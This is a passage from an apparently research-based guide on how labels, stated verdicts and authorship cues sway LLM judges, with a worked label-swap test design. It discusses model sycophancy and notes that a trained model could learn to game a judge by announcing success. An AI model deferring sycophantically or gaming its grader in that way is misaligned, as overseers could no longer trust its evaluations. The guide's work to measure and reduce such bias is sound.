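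| Reviewer's accuracy | Items where they disagree | Of these, reviewer right | Net without the warning | Net with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 10 | −4.2 | −0.8 |
| 75% | 35 | 15 | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| 90% | 26 | 18 | +4.0 | +1.8 |

If the reviewer is right half the time, the warning still does more good than harm. At 75 per cent it makes almost no difference, and at 90 per cent it lowers the judge's score by about two correct verdicts per 100. Even without the warning, the judge would get only 84 verdicts per 100 right in the 90 per cent case, so anyone who knew the reviewer was that accurate would do better to accept the review and skip the judge.

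The real figures would depend on how often reviewers and judges make the same mistakes. If both tend to fail on the same hard items, the reviewer will correct the judge less often than the table suggests. The flip rates could also change if the judge learned from experience that the reviews were usually reliable.

The experiment also can't measure how much a judge relies on a stated verdict that matches the one it would have reached alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which concerns people who receive advice from AI systems, notes that nobody can infer how much a person relied on advice that matched their first decision. It therefore measures reliance only where the two differ, as Brown and colleagues do. If the reviewer and the judge both miss a fault, for example, the stated verdict could make the judge stop looking sooner without changing its final verdict.

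### Calibrating the judge or hiding the verdict

Brown and colleagues argue that developers should calibrate judges to use earlier verdicts well instead of hiding those verdicts. A calibrated judge would accept the expert's verdict only if its own investigation supported it. Researchers apply a similar standard to people who take advice from AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) quotes a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference.

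The case for calibration depends on the helpful flips that a simpler remedy would lose. Only about a third of the helpful flips, roughly 10 of the 30 percentage points, came from a new check. With the guard instruction, 12 points remained. Brown and colleagues don't report the reasons for the remaining flips, so they could include nearly all the well-founded corrections or very few. If the guard instruction mostly removed lucky guesses, the judge lost less real skill than the table implies.

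Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, favour leaving irrelevant earlier evaluations out of the prompt. Their judges had no tools. In one test, GPT-4.1 sorted messages from marketing campaigns into three classes after seeing a wrong earlier label. It switched to that label on 10.2 per cent of the messages it had classified correctly without seeing one. This fell to 4.3 per cent when the prompt told it to disregard such information. The same warning didn't help with numerical grades. On a summarisation task, a record of an earlier low score reduced GPT-4.1's grade by 0.43 points out of 5 without the warning and 0.46 with it.

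The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Kapetanovic and colleagues used random earlier scores and earlier labels that were always wrong, so hiding them could only help. In the experiment with tools, the stated verdict was sometimes true, and a judge could check whether it was.

Calibration may require training rather than a better prompt. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of both rejecting misleading arguments and accepting correct ones. The training raised its accuracy on safety questions after misleading persuasion from 4.2 to 76.5 per cent. They report that it also made the model more open to valid corrections, which neither a prompt nor training in resistance alone achieved. The model answered multiple-choice questions without tools, so the result only suggests an approach to try when training a judge.

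Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their stated verdict is unusually blunt and that they tried few realistic alternatives. The verdict gave no reason and named no particular fault. A real reviewer's note would often identify the requirement the agent missed, and a judge with tools could check that directly.

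## What the experiments have in common, where they differ, and what could explain them

In most of these experiments, researchers changed only the words attached to a piece of work, and verdicts moved in the direction the words suggested. The table gives a main result from seven of them.

| Study | Label | Task and judges | Measure | Effect | Could the judge check the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
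| Malacaria and Zhang | "Optimal" on a poor plan | Grading cyber defences; 4 judges | Grade, 1 to 6 | +1.68 | Partly, by tracing attack paths |
| Marioriyad and colleagues | "Expert" against "unknown" | Choosing between answers; GPT-4o | Net preference | 18 points | Only from its own knowledge |
| Sun and colleagues | "Human" against "AI" | Rating health answers; 8 judges | Trust score | Higher for "human" with all 8 | Only from its own knowledge |
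| Saraf and colleagues | Model names | Judging blog posts; 3 judges | Votes and ratings | Up to 50 points in votes, 12 in ratings | Only from its own knowledge |
| Chae and colleagues | "Your own" against "another language model" | Scoring story ingredients; 10 judges | Score, 1 to 7 | +0.43 | No right answer exists |
| Tapwal and colleagues | "LLM" against "TradML" | Choosing between similar summaries; 5 small judges | Verdicts moved | 29 to 71 points | Yes, against the document |
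| Brown and colleagues | An expert's false verdict | Passing or failing agents' work; 4 judges | Correct verdicts lost | 11 to 38% | Yes, with tools |

Some labels had little effect. Gender labels produced no consistent preference, and in Nahar and colleagues' study of news comments, the models' ratings hardly depended on the stated author.

The table can't be used to rank the labels by strength, even with every result converted to a percentage, because the studies made different comparisons. Malacaria and Zhang compared a labelled grade with a blind one, while Chae and colleagues' 0.43 points is the difference between two opposite labels. Their "your own" label added only 0.15 points to the blind scores. The studies also chose items differently. Tapwal and colleagues used summaries so similar that a small effect could decide the vote, whereas Brown and colleagues counted only cases in which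 the judge had been right and the expert was wrong.

The same label effect can look large or small in a pass/fail test, depending on how often the work would pass without the label. Suppose a label raises a judge's estimate of two pieces of work by half a standard deviation each. If one would otherwise pass 50 per cent of the time and the other 95 per cent, their pass rates rise to 69 and 98 per cent.

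### Praise and blame

False praise raised the poor cyber defence's score by 1.68 of the 4.24 points available, while false blame lowered the optimal defence's score by only 0.44 of 3.82. Brown and colleagues mostly found that false blame had the larger effect. Over all their items, a false report of failure overturned 43 per cent of Opus 4.7's correct passes, and a false report of success overturned 25 per cent of its correct fails. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 36 and 13 per cent. False reports of success had a slightly larger effect on Sonnet 4.6 (10 and 12 per cent) and Qwen3-235B (23 and 28 per cent), but only because of SWE-bench Verified. Without that dataset, Qwen3-235B's figures were 55 and 24 per cent.

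In two other experiments, the negative label also had a larger effect than the positive one. In Chae and colleagues' study, the label "another language model" lowered scores more than "your own" raised them. Sun and colleagues' comparison with a meaningless tag suggested that the "AI" label lowered trust more than the "human" label raised it.

The cyber-defence result is therefore the exception. That experiment was also the only one to give one item a distinctive name in a list where the others had codes. Standing out may have added to the effect of praise and offset some of the effect of blame, but this explanation is untested because the experiment had no neutral but distinctive name. The verdict format could also contribute, since one shortcoming is enough to fail a task but may lower a plan by only one grade on a six-grade scale.

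### Model names and criteria

Model names shifted votes by up to 50 percentage points in Saraf and colleagues' experiment, but Malacaria and Zhang found an average shift of zero in grades. Much of this difference comes from comparing votes with grades. Saraf and colleagues' ratings moved by at most 12 points out of 100, and the largest shift for any judge in the cyber-defence study was 0.33 grades, about 7 per cent of the range. Malacaria and Zhang's average is also limited to portfolios that carried the judge's own name.

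The effect of criteria also varied between studies. In the cyber-defence study, the label shift was 1.68 when the prompt explained how to assess risk and 2.23 when it only listed things to consider. In Tapwal and colleagues' study, labels shifted the judges more when they had four criteria, although much of the increase came from extra ties that a label could break. Brown and colleagues' checklist, which required evidence for each requirement, reduced harmful flips only from 18 to 16 per cent.

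All three results are consistent with the idea that instructions help if they give the judge a method it would not otherwise use. Tapwal and colleagues' four criteria gave no such method, and demanding evidence adds little if the judge already has the evidence and defers anyway. This explanation is also untested, because no experiment has compared these kinds of instruction on the same task with the same labels.

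### Five explanations and their predictions

| Explanation | How the label works | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony | The judge treats the label as evidence from someone who may know | Larger shifts for reliable sources and unsure judges; none if the judge knows the labels are random |
| Anchoring | The judge starts from the value the label suggests and adjusts too little | Even a meaningless number moves the grade, and its source matters little |
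| Salience | An item that stands out gets more attention | A neutral but distinctive name also raises the grade |
| Sycophancy | Training on human approval has taught the model to agree | Larger shifts for the user's own opinion, and after such training |
| Shortcut | The judge relies on the label when the work is hard to assess | Larger shifts on hard items, and little or none on easy ones |

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Unlike the others, testimony also provides a way to calculate how far a reasonable judge should move, and so to tell whether a judge moved too far.

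### How much a label should count

The calculation uses odds. A judge starts with the odds that a claim is true, based on the work itself, and multiplies them by how much likelier the label is if the claim is true than if it is false:

odds with the label = odds from the work × likelihood ratio of the label

Suppose the contents of a portfolio give odds of 1 to 50 that it is the best one available, a probability of about 2 per cent, and that people are ten times more likely to write "optimal" on the best portfolio than on any other. Seeing the label then changes the odds to 10 to 50, or 1 to 5. That raises the probability to about 17 per cent, so the portfolio still probably isn't the best.

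To turn this into a grade, assume the judge gives this portfolio a 6 if it is the best and about 1.7 if it isn't. Its expected grade is then 1.76 without the label, which matches the blind average, and 2.40 with it. The judges actually gave it 3.44 with the label. To justify that grade, the label "optimal" would have to be about 34 times as likely to appear on the best portfolio as on another.

This version may be unfair to the judges, because people are also more likely to call a good plan optimal than a terrible one. The next table allows for that. It assumes that each higher grade makes the label more likely by the same factor, or each lower grade for the label "poor". It also treats the published spread of blind grades as the judge's uncertainty about the portfolio. The ratios compare the two ends of the scale.

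| Portfolio and label | Blind | Predicted, ratio 10 | Predicted, ratio 38 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, called optimal | 1.76 | 2.68 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| Optimal, called optimal | 4.82 | 5.41 | 5.61 | 5.80 |
| Optimal, called poor | 4.82 | 3.85 | 3.25 | 4.38 |

A ratio of 38, chosen to fit the poor portfolio, also nearly fits the correctly praised one, so the judges behaved roughly as if "optimal" were strong testimony in both cases. They gave the label "poor" much less weight, since the observed 4.38 corresponds to a ratio of only about 3. It is hard to see why a reasonable judge would trust praise so much more than criticism, because people have more reason to oversell their own plans than to criticize them.

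The ratio of 38 is probably too low as well. The spread of blind grades includes differences between judges, graphs and budgets, so it overstates how unsure any one judge was. A judge that was nearly certain a plan was very bad would need stronger testimony to change its grade as much.

The same formula applies to stated verdicts. In the database example from Brown and colleagues' study, Sonnet 4.6 passed the work with a confidence of 0.99 when it saw no verdict, and failed it with a confidence of 0.7 after seeing the expert's claim. If those figures are probabilities, the odds of failure rose from 1:99 to 7:3, which implies a likelihood ratio of 231. To justify that change, an expert who was equally accurate about successes and failures would have to be right 99.6 per cent of the time. The prompt contained no evidence that the expert was that accurate.

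### When deference is justified

A judge should change its verdict when the likelihood ratio of the testimony exceeds the judge's prior odds against the claim. If a reviewer is right 90 per cent of the time and makes mistakes independently of the judge, the ratio is 9. When this reviewer reports failure, a judge that was 80 per cent sure the work succeeded should change its verdict, because the probability of failure rises from 20 to 69 per cent. A judge that was 95 per cent sure should keep its verdict, because the probability of failure rises only to 32 per cent.

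Deferring to a reviewer makes most sense if the reviewer saw something the judge can't see, or has a good record on similar work. According to *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, research on trust between people and their partners supports basing reliance on accumulated evidence. A judge that gets one anonymous label in one prompt has no such record to use.

It also matters how good the judge is on its own. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 open-weight models multiple-choice questions in maths, law and medicine. After each question they added a line saying that a particular kind of person thought the answer was, for example, B. The person had one of four levels of expertise, which in medicine ranged from a first-year student to a board-certified physician.

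Without an endorsement, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3 per cent of one set of medical questions correctly. A wrong endorsement from the first-year student lowered its accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, and one from the physician lowered it by 35.6. When the physician endorsed the right answer, accuracy rose by 38.1 points. Mammen and colleagues call this authority bias, but a model that is right only about half the time would do better to follow a real physician who is right 80 per cent of the time. The fault is in the experiment's invented endorsements, half of which were wrong by design.

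Testimony therefore explains why the source matters, and it fits Brown and colleagues' finding that a domain expert was more persuasive than an earlier language-model judge. It doesn't explain why a judge with decisive evidence would defer to an unknown expert. Nobody has tested its clearest prediction, that the shift should disappear when the judge is told that the labels were assigned at random.

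### Anchoring and salience

The best evidence for anchoring comes from Kapetanovic and colleagues, who found that random earlier scores shifted GPT-4.1's numerical grades even when the prompt told it to ignore them. But a judge could still treat an earlier score as evidence of quality. A cleaner test would tell the judge that the score was chosen at random.

The simplest form of anchoring doesn't fit the cyber-defence results. If it were correct, judges would move a similar fraction of the way towards the end of the scale that the label points to in all three conditions. They moved 40 per cent of the way for the poor portfolio called optimal, 83 per cent for the optimal one called optimal, and 12 per cent for the optimal one called poor. Anchoring also doesn't explain why the same claim has a larger effect when it comes from an expert.

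Changing a note's position does not rule out anchoring as an explanation for its effect. Brown and colleagues' strongest note had an effect of 77 per cent in the system prompt and 66 per cent after the record of the agent's work. A judge that anchors on the first thing it reads should be much less affected by the later note, but the judge could have used the note as the starting point for its grade in either position, because both came before it wrote its answer.

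Salience can't explain all the results. Chae and colleagues' judges saw one set of story ingredients at a time, so there was no other set for it to stand out from. Brown and colleagues also tried a note that named a source but made no claim, and it had about the same effect as a placebo note of equal length, so the claim itself mattered. The strongest evidence for salience is the supposedly uninformative badge in Tapwal and colleagues' study, which affected three of their five judges almost as much as the source labels did. But their judges were small and the summaries nearly equal, so the result may not apply to the stronger judges in the cyber-defence study.

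### Sycophancy and the shortcut

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven small models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, adding a user opinion such as "I believe the right answer is B" that always named a wrong option. The models picked that option 63.7 per cent of the time on average, with a range from 46.6 to 95.1 per cent. Random guessing among the four options would pick it 25 per cent of the time.

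"I believe" also had a stronger effect than "they believe", which is expected if models have learned to please the person they are answering. Sycophancy is therefore a less natural explanation for the effect of labels on work, because these labels usually report a third party's opinion or have no stated author.

Two of the seven models, OPT 6.7B and Pythia 6.9B, had learned only to predict text, with no training on human approval. They still followed the user's wrong answer more often than chance, so approval training may strengthen the tendency but can't be the only cause. These models could be repeating an answer that appears in the prompt. Nobody has tested whether a judge responds more to labels after approval training than before it.

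The shortcut explanation has broader support. In Mammen and colleagues' study, models changed their answers most readily on maths, which the researchers found surprising because maths is the most objective subject. But without an endorsement, the models got only 18 to 36 per cent of the maths problems right, compared with 26 to 63 per cent on one of the medical sets. If models use endorsements as a shortcut, they should follow them more often on problems they can't solve. Tapwal and colleagues' results also support this explanation, since their judges nearly always called identical summaries ties, whatever the labels were.

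The Claude judges with tools are the main difficulty for this explanation. In most of their harmful flips, they had already collected the evidence they needed, so the work was no longer hard to assess. A shortcut may explain why a judge skips a check, but not why it does the check and then ignores the result. Label shifts for each graph in the cyber-defence study would test the explanation more directly.

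### Evidence from inside models

A language model processes a prompt through a series of layers. Wang and colleagues used a method called the logit lens to estimate which answer a model would give if it stopped at each layer. They turned the raw scores for the four options into a decision score:

decision score of x = (score of x − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

The first measure scores each option from 0 for the least favoured to 1 for the most favoured. In Llama 3.1 8B, neither the correct answer nor the user's wrong one had a clear lead in the first ten layers. The results for the two prompts began to diverge between layers 16 and 19, where the model moved towards the user's answer if the prompt included the user's opinion and towards the correct answer if it didn't. A second measure, which compares the full set of predicted words under the two prompts, rose sharply only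 in the last layers and peaked around layer 23.

These are correlations, so Wang and colleagues also used activation patching, which replaces some of the internal values from one run with those from another. They report that intervening at the critical layers can reduce agreement with the user, which is better evidence that these layers help cause it.

Llama never developed a strong preference for the correct answer when the prompt included the opinion, but Brown and colleagues' over-trusting judges wrote down the right conclusion and then reversed it. The tasks could explain this difference, since Llama had to answer with a single letter, while the judges investigated over many steps and could reach a conclusion before weighing the expert's claim.

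Wang and colleagues found that a user's claimed expertise had little effect, whereas Mammen and colleagues found that the source's expertise had a strong one. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, each model's rate of agreement varied by no more than 4.4 percentage points between users who claimed to be beginners, intermediates and experts. The models' internal representations of these users largely overlapped, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the models don't encode the user's expertise.

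The wording may explain the conflict. One of Wang and colleagues' experts is a professor of computer science, whose expertise has little bearing on most of MMLU's 57 subjects. Mammen and colleagues matched the expert to the subject and attributed the opinion to a third person. Their pattern also has exceptions. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in maths rose by about 3 points whether the professor endorsed the right answer or a wrong one. Qwen 2.5 14B's accuracy in maths rose from 29.5 to 48 per cent even when a high-school student endorsed a wrong answer, which suggests that some scores without an endorsement understate what the models can do.

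Mammen and colleagues also looked for how the models represent expertise internally. They wrote correct answers in the style of a professor and of a high-school student, without naming either, and averaged the difference in the models' internal activity. They report that subtracting this difference while a model worked made it less susceptible to experts' endorsements of wrong answers. Since the difference came only from writing style, the result suggests that models associate expert style with expert titles. If the subtraction also made models ignore experts who were right, it would have the same drawback as a warning in the prompt.

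There may be no single internal mechanism. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared agreement about facts with agreement about opinions. Gemma 3 12B represented the two similarly, while Llama 3.1 8B represented them more distinctly. Grading often mixes fact and opinion, so a correction that works for one model or one kind of question may not work for another. Most of this internal evidence comes from small models answering questions. Sun and colleagues examined models while they were judging, but their attention measurements don't show what caused the scores.

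### Do stronger or newer models shift less?

The available evidence doesn't show that they do. Opus 4.7 was the most accurate of Brown and colleagues' four judges when it saw no verdict, but it abandoned more correct verdicts than any of the others when shown a false one. The next table shows each judge's accuracy when the expert contradicted it on every item, so it counts changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong.

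| Judge | Accuracy without a verdict | Accuracy when always contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 62.3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 62.8% |

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that four judges from three families are too few to separate ability from other differences in training. But their results show that better judges are not always more resistant to label effects.

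Chae and colleagues' ten judges show no clear trend either. The difference between the "own" and "other" labels was 0.30 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.32 for GPT-5.5 and 0.64 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the most useful comparison, between two models from the same family, the difference was 0.62 for Qwen3.6-Plus and 0.65 for the open-weight Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

Mammen and colleagues report that reasoning models were about as susceptible as other models. A professor's wrong endorsement lowered accuracy in maths by 16.9 points for Olmo 3.1 32B Think and by 16.5 for the version without extended reasoning. But they read the probability of each answer directly, without letting the models write out their reasoning. Training a model to reason therefore doesn't remove the effect, though writing out the reasoning might. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* let models reason first and found them less susceptible.

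Popov used the newest judges of any label experiment: Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. File names had only small effects on their scores, but Popov didn't run the same test on older models. Nobody appears to have repeated the cyber-defence experiment's test of the "optimal" label on judges newer than its original four.

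## How to design and test an evaluation that labels do not sway

Nobody has tested a complete procedure for keeping labels from influencing a judge. The experiments support some of the steps below, and the rest are inferences from how labels get into a prompt and how they affect the judge.

| Step | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| 1. List every word that describes the work or its source | Inference |
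| 2. Replace names with random codes and shuffle the items | Names and order both affect verdicts, but nobody has compared different kinds of code |
| 3. Remove claims the work makes about itself | One test, which found no average benefit |
| 4. State the criterion exactly | The false "optimal" label won less often when the prompt defined risk |
| 5. Choose a format that keeps good and bad work apart | Tested only together with another change |
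| 6. Check some verdicts against a known answer | Finds errors but does not prevent them |
| 7. Swap the labels and count what changes | Several studies have used this test |
| 8. If an earlier verdict has to stay, reveal it after a blind grade | Untested |

### Preparing the prompt

The list in step 1 should come from the finished prompt, as the model receives it. A template doesn't show the file names, headings and reviewers' notes that a script will insert later. If the judge has tools, the list should also cover what they can return, such as a folder called "verified_solutions". The system prompt and the end of the prompt need the closest reading, because in the experiment by Brown and colleagues, a false note had more effect in those places than among the agent's own messages. A description is a label if the work would be the same without it.

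Replacing names with codes lets the judge refer to an item without learning anything about it. Malacaria and Zhang used "defender_A" to "defender_H", but letters have an order, and "A" is a top mark in many schools. Nobody knows whether that affects a judge. Random strings such as "K7Q" avoid the problem with no drawback. Every item needs the same kind of code, because one distinctive name may attract attention. Drawing new codes for each prompt also prevents a judge from carrying over an opinion of "K7Q" from earlier in the conversation.

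Randomizing the codes does not randomize the order of the items. If the script always lists the solver's plan first, any preference for the first position will look like a preference for that plan. With two items, the judge can see both orders. Eight items have 40,320 possible orders, but rotating the list by one place per prompt puts every item in every position once in eight prompts.

Step 3 applies only to claims that the judge is not grading. An evaluation of an agent's honesty has to include the agent's closing message, but an evaluation of its code can replace "all tests pass" with the actual test output, which gives the judge the same kind of information in a form it can trust. The benefit is uncertain, since Li found that hiding closing messages made no difference on average to how often judges accepted failed work. But the step takes little effort, and the messages may still have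 misled judges on some tasks.

An exact criterion gives the judge a basis for its decision other than the label. Malacaria and Zhang's mislabelled plan won more often when the prompt no longer explained how to assess risk. A useful criterion describes a check, such as "find the path with the weakest protection", not just a quality, such as "robustness". Grade definitions should also avoid words that might appear in a label. In the main cyber-defence prompt, the labels nearly matched the definitions of two grades.

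The published evidence doesn't settle whether words or numbers work better as a grading format. Malacaria and Zhang recommend categories or comparisons, but a short trial is a better guide. In the trial, the judge grades the same 20 or 30 items in each format, including some known to be good and some known to be poor. Dividing the gap between the two groups by the typical spread of grades within a group makes scales of different lengths comparable. The format with the largest result leaves the most room for a label to shift grades without reversing the ranking.

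An evaluation needs problems with known answers because a judge can ignore every label and still be wrong. The blind judges in the cyber-defence experiment underrated Claude's plans on the complex graphs, and only comparison with the solver's answers revealed this. Malacaria and Zhang therefore advise checking language models' recommendations against a formal method. Their solver took a few seconds per problem, so where such a tool exists, it could replace the judge for the part it can calculate. The judge could then focus on whether the solver's assumptions are realistic, such as the estimates of each control's strength.

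### What a judge can still recognise

Even when the author's name is hidden, a judge may recognise its own phrasing, or it may prefer an answer because it agrees with its content. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to remove clues to authorship from the text itself.

Mahbub and Feng used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages averaging 4,200 words. Each judge compared its own answer and explanation with another model's, with no names attached, and exactly one of the two answers was correct. The important cases were those where the judge's own answer was wrong. They had a separate model replace two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms, then repeated the comparison. The table gives the results for four of the nine judges.

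| Judge | Chose the rival's correct answer: before | After | Recognised its own answers: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Replacing two words with synonyms raised accuracy by 3 to 7 percentage points in these cases. Three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. Some of those errors will be ordinary failures to understand the passage, as Roytburg and colleagues would point out, but that doesn't explain why changing two words helped.

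The new words could have helped by making the judge's explanation worse. To check, Mahbub and Feng hired 30 people to compare the versions of 500 explanations. The comparisons showed no difference in quality. The replacements also changed a judge's preferences much more when the altered explanation was its own than when two other models had written the answers. Both results support the idea that the judge was reacting to familiar wording. Recognition can't fully account for the effect, though, because Mistral-Small gained the most even though it had rarely recognised its own answers before the replacements.

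Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style completely by having the judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers sounded like the judge. Self-preference and self-recognition both rose, although they had expected self-preference to fall further. With style no longer a clue, the judges apparently chose the answer they agreed with. Rewriting cannot remove the effect of that agreement without changing what the answer claims.

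Rewriting has other drawbacks. Across all questions with one correct answer, including those the judge had got right, the synonyms changed accuracy by between −2.8 points (DeepSeek-V3) and +5.4 points (Llama 3.1 8B). Six of the nine judges improved. Mahbub and Feng altered only the judge's own answer. A fair evaluation would have to treat every answer alike, and they did not test this. Rewriting also makes no sense if wording is part of what the judge is grading.

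Code offers more freedom, because a program can look different and still do the same thing. Mahbub and Feng restyled a judge's faulty programs without changing their output. With this change, Llama 3.3 70B chose GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct programs over its own faulty ones 54.6 per cent of the time, up from 22.7 per cent. Those percentages closely match 12 and 5 out of 22, so the sample was probably small.

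To find out how much the blind condition leaves visible, evaluators can train a simple classifier to guess the source of each item, as Chae and colleagues did with their story ingredients. Asking the judge itself is less reliable, because models tend to attribute to themselves the text they rate higher. If the classifier succeeds, the source is still detectable without the label, and anyone publishing the results should say so.

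### A label-swap test, worked through

Suppose a team wants to know whether the word "expert" sways a judge that compares two answers. All the results in this example are invented. The team collects 200 pairs of answers, each to a different question, and calls the answers in each pair X and Y in its own records. In the first run, the judge sees X under the heading "expert answer" and Y under a random code. The second run swaps the headings. Each pair keeps the same order in both runs, and X comes first in half of the pairs.

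The team also runs two controls. In the blind rerun, the judge sees each pair twice with random codes on both answers, which shows how many verdicts change without any label. The salience control replaces "expert answer" with "blue answer", which stands out just as much but gives no reason to prefer the answer.

| Comparison | X to Y | Y to X | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Expert" moves from X to Y | 30 | 8 | 162 |
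| "Blue" moves from X to Y | 14 | 8 | 178 |
| Blind, then blind again | 9 | 7 | 184 |

In the first row, 30 verdicts followed the "expert" label and 8 moved the other way. If the label had no effect, a changed verdict would be equally likely to go in either direction. McNemar's test checks this using only the verdicts that changed:

(30 − 8)² ÷ (30 + 8) = 484 ÷ 38 = 12.7

A result above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time, and one of 12.7 or more about 0.04 per cent of the time, so the label almost certainly had an effect. The net change was 22 verdicts in 200, or 11 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval about 5 to 17).

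The team shouldn't simply report that 38 verdicts changed, because 16 changed in the blind rerun with no label at all, about eight in each direction. The eight verdicts that moved away from the "expert" label match that rate, so they were probably noise. Some judges give identical answers to identical prompts, so rerunning the same prompts would make the noise look like zero. Using new random codes in the rerun would still show how sensitive the judge is to a change that shouldn't matter.

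For the "blue" label the statistic is 36 ÷ 22 = 1.6, which is not significant. But the net movement was 3 points, with an interval from about −2 to 8, so salience could still account for much of the 11 points. Separating the effect of salience from that of the label's meaning would take more pairs.

None of this shows that the judge made mistakes, because the paired answers might be equally good. To test for mistakes, the team adds 40 pairs in which one answer contains a planted error, such as a wrong unit in a calculation, and labels the faulty answer "expert". Suppose the judge picks the faulty answer in 2 pairs without the label and in 9 with it, and no verdict switches from the faulty answer to the sound one. If the label had no effect, all seven changes would go the same way about 1.6 per cent of the time. The planted errors have to be plausible, because a judge may reject an obviously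 faulty answer whatever its label.

The team should keep pairs on which the judge's choice depends on the order of the answers. Mahbub and Feng discarded such pairs because they wanted a clear verdict to mark as right or wrong. The answers in these pairs are probably the closest in quality, which would make the judge's choice easiest for a label to change. Leaving the pairs out of a test of labels would then make the judge look more resistant than it is.

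Earlier studies have used parts of this design. Marioriyad and colleagues swapped labels between answers, and Tapwal and colleagues added a badge that was meant to carry no information. Brown and colleagues compared majority verdicts from three runs and included a placebo note of the same length as the real one. No study in this field appears to have combined a label swap, a blind rerun, a neutral but distinctive name and planted errors.

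### How many items the test needs

For grades, the test compares each item's score with and without the label and averages the differences. The number of items depends on the smallest shift worth detecting and on how much the differences vary between items, measured by their standard deviation:

items needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ shift)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the shift if it is real. With a standard deviation of 1.2 and a shift of 0.3, the formula gives 7.84 × 16 = 125.4, which rounds up to 126 items.

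| Shift to detect | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46 |
| 0.3 | 126 |
| 0.2 | 283 |
| 0.1 | 1,129 |

A pilot run on 20 or 30 items gives a rough standard deviation. The items must be independent, so eight plans graded in one response don't count as eight items. A team that wants 126 independent differences should grade 126 separate problems.

If items are scarce, running each one several times can reduce the number needed. Suppose that run-to-run noise contributes 1.0 of the total variance of 1.44 (1.2 squared), and real differences in how items respond to the label contribute the other 0.44. Averaging three runs in each condition cuts the noise to 0.33, which reduces the number of items from 126 to 68 but raises the number of calls from 252 to 408. The extra calls are worthwhile if a person has to check every item by hand, but not if new items are easy to produce.

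### Deciding whether a shift matters

A statistically significant shift may be too small to affect any decision. It is useful to compare the shift with the smallest quality gap the evaluation has to resolve, because a label reverses a ranking when its shift exceeds that gap.

A shift of 0.3 points is a tenth of the gap between the optimal and poor cyber-defence plans, so it wouldn't stop a judge from rejecting the worst plan. But it would be a serious problem when choosing between the better plans, since the optimal plan led Gemini's by only 0.19. If the label added 0.3 points to the lower plan in each neighbouring pair of the blind ranking, it would reverse four of the seven pairs.

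To show that a label is harmless, the team should look at the end of the confidence interval furthest from zero. With 126 items and a standard deviation of 1.2, the interval extends about 0.21 on each side of the estimate, so a measured shift of 0.05 would be compatible with a true shift of 0.26, which is enough to put Gemini's plan first. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 on each side would take about 554 items.

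Judges used to train other models need a stricter standard. If a model can write the label itself, for example by announcing success at the end of its work, training could reward it for doing so more often. The effect could then grow, even if the label initially shifts scores too little to change any ranking. This is an inference from how such training works, not a result from the label experiments.

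A report of the test should give the complete prompt, the exact version of the judge and the service used to reach it, because Popov found that the same file name could have different effects through different services. It should also include the number of independent responses, the blind averages, the shift with its interval, and the results of each control. For verdicts, it should give the number that changed in each direction (30 and 8), not just the net difference of 22. It should also show results for individual judges and groups of items, since opposite effects can average to zero.

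### Why a panel can share the error

Malacaria and Zhang recommend combining several judges, and the blind grades support this. As a judge, ChatGPT scored the simple Greedy rule above Claude's plans, while Gemini scored Coverage above them. These quirks differed between judges, so averaging reduced their effect. For example, ChatGPT's much higher grades for Greedy under the shorter prompt raised the four-judge average by only 0.37.

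The false "optimal" label affected every judge, so the panel's average for the mislabelled plan was still far above its blind average. In symbols, if each judge's error is a shared shift s plus a personal quirk u, the average error of k judges is:

s + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₖ) ÷ k

Adding judges shrinks the second part but leaves s unchanged. A larger panel can even make the problem harder to notice, because the judges agree with one another and their average looks precise.

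Majority voting has the same weakness. If three judges each independently prefer a mislabelled plan 30 per cent of the time, the majority prefers it about 22 per cent of the time. If they all make the mistake on the same plans, the rate stays at 30 per cent. The overall win rate in Malacaria and Zhang's numerical experiment was 71 per cent. If each judge preferred the mislabelled plan that often, a majority of three independent judges would prefer it about 80 per cent of the time.

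A panel is a remedy for the quirks of individual judges, including a judge's preference for its own work. Mahbub and Feng suggest using a majority vote for that purpose and not letting a model judge an evaluation in which it competes. Neither measure replaces removing the labels. The team should run the swap test on each judge separately, because the panel's average can't show whether one judge's scores shifted a lot or every judge's scores shifted a little.

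### Correcting the scores afterwards

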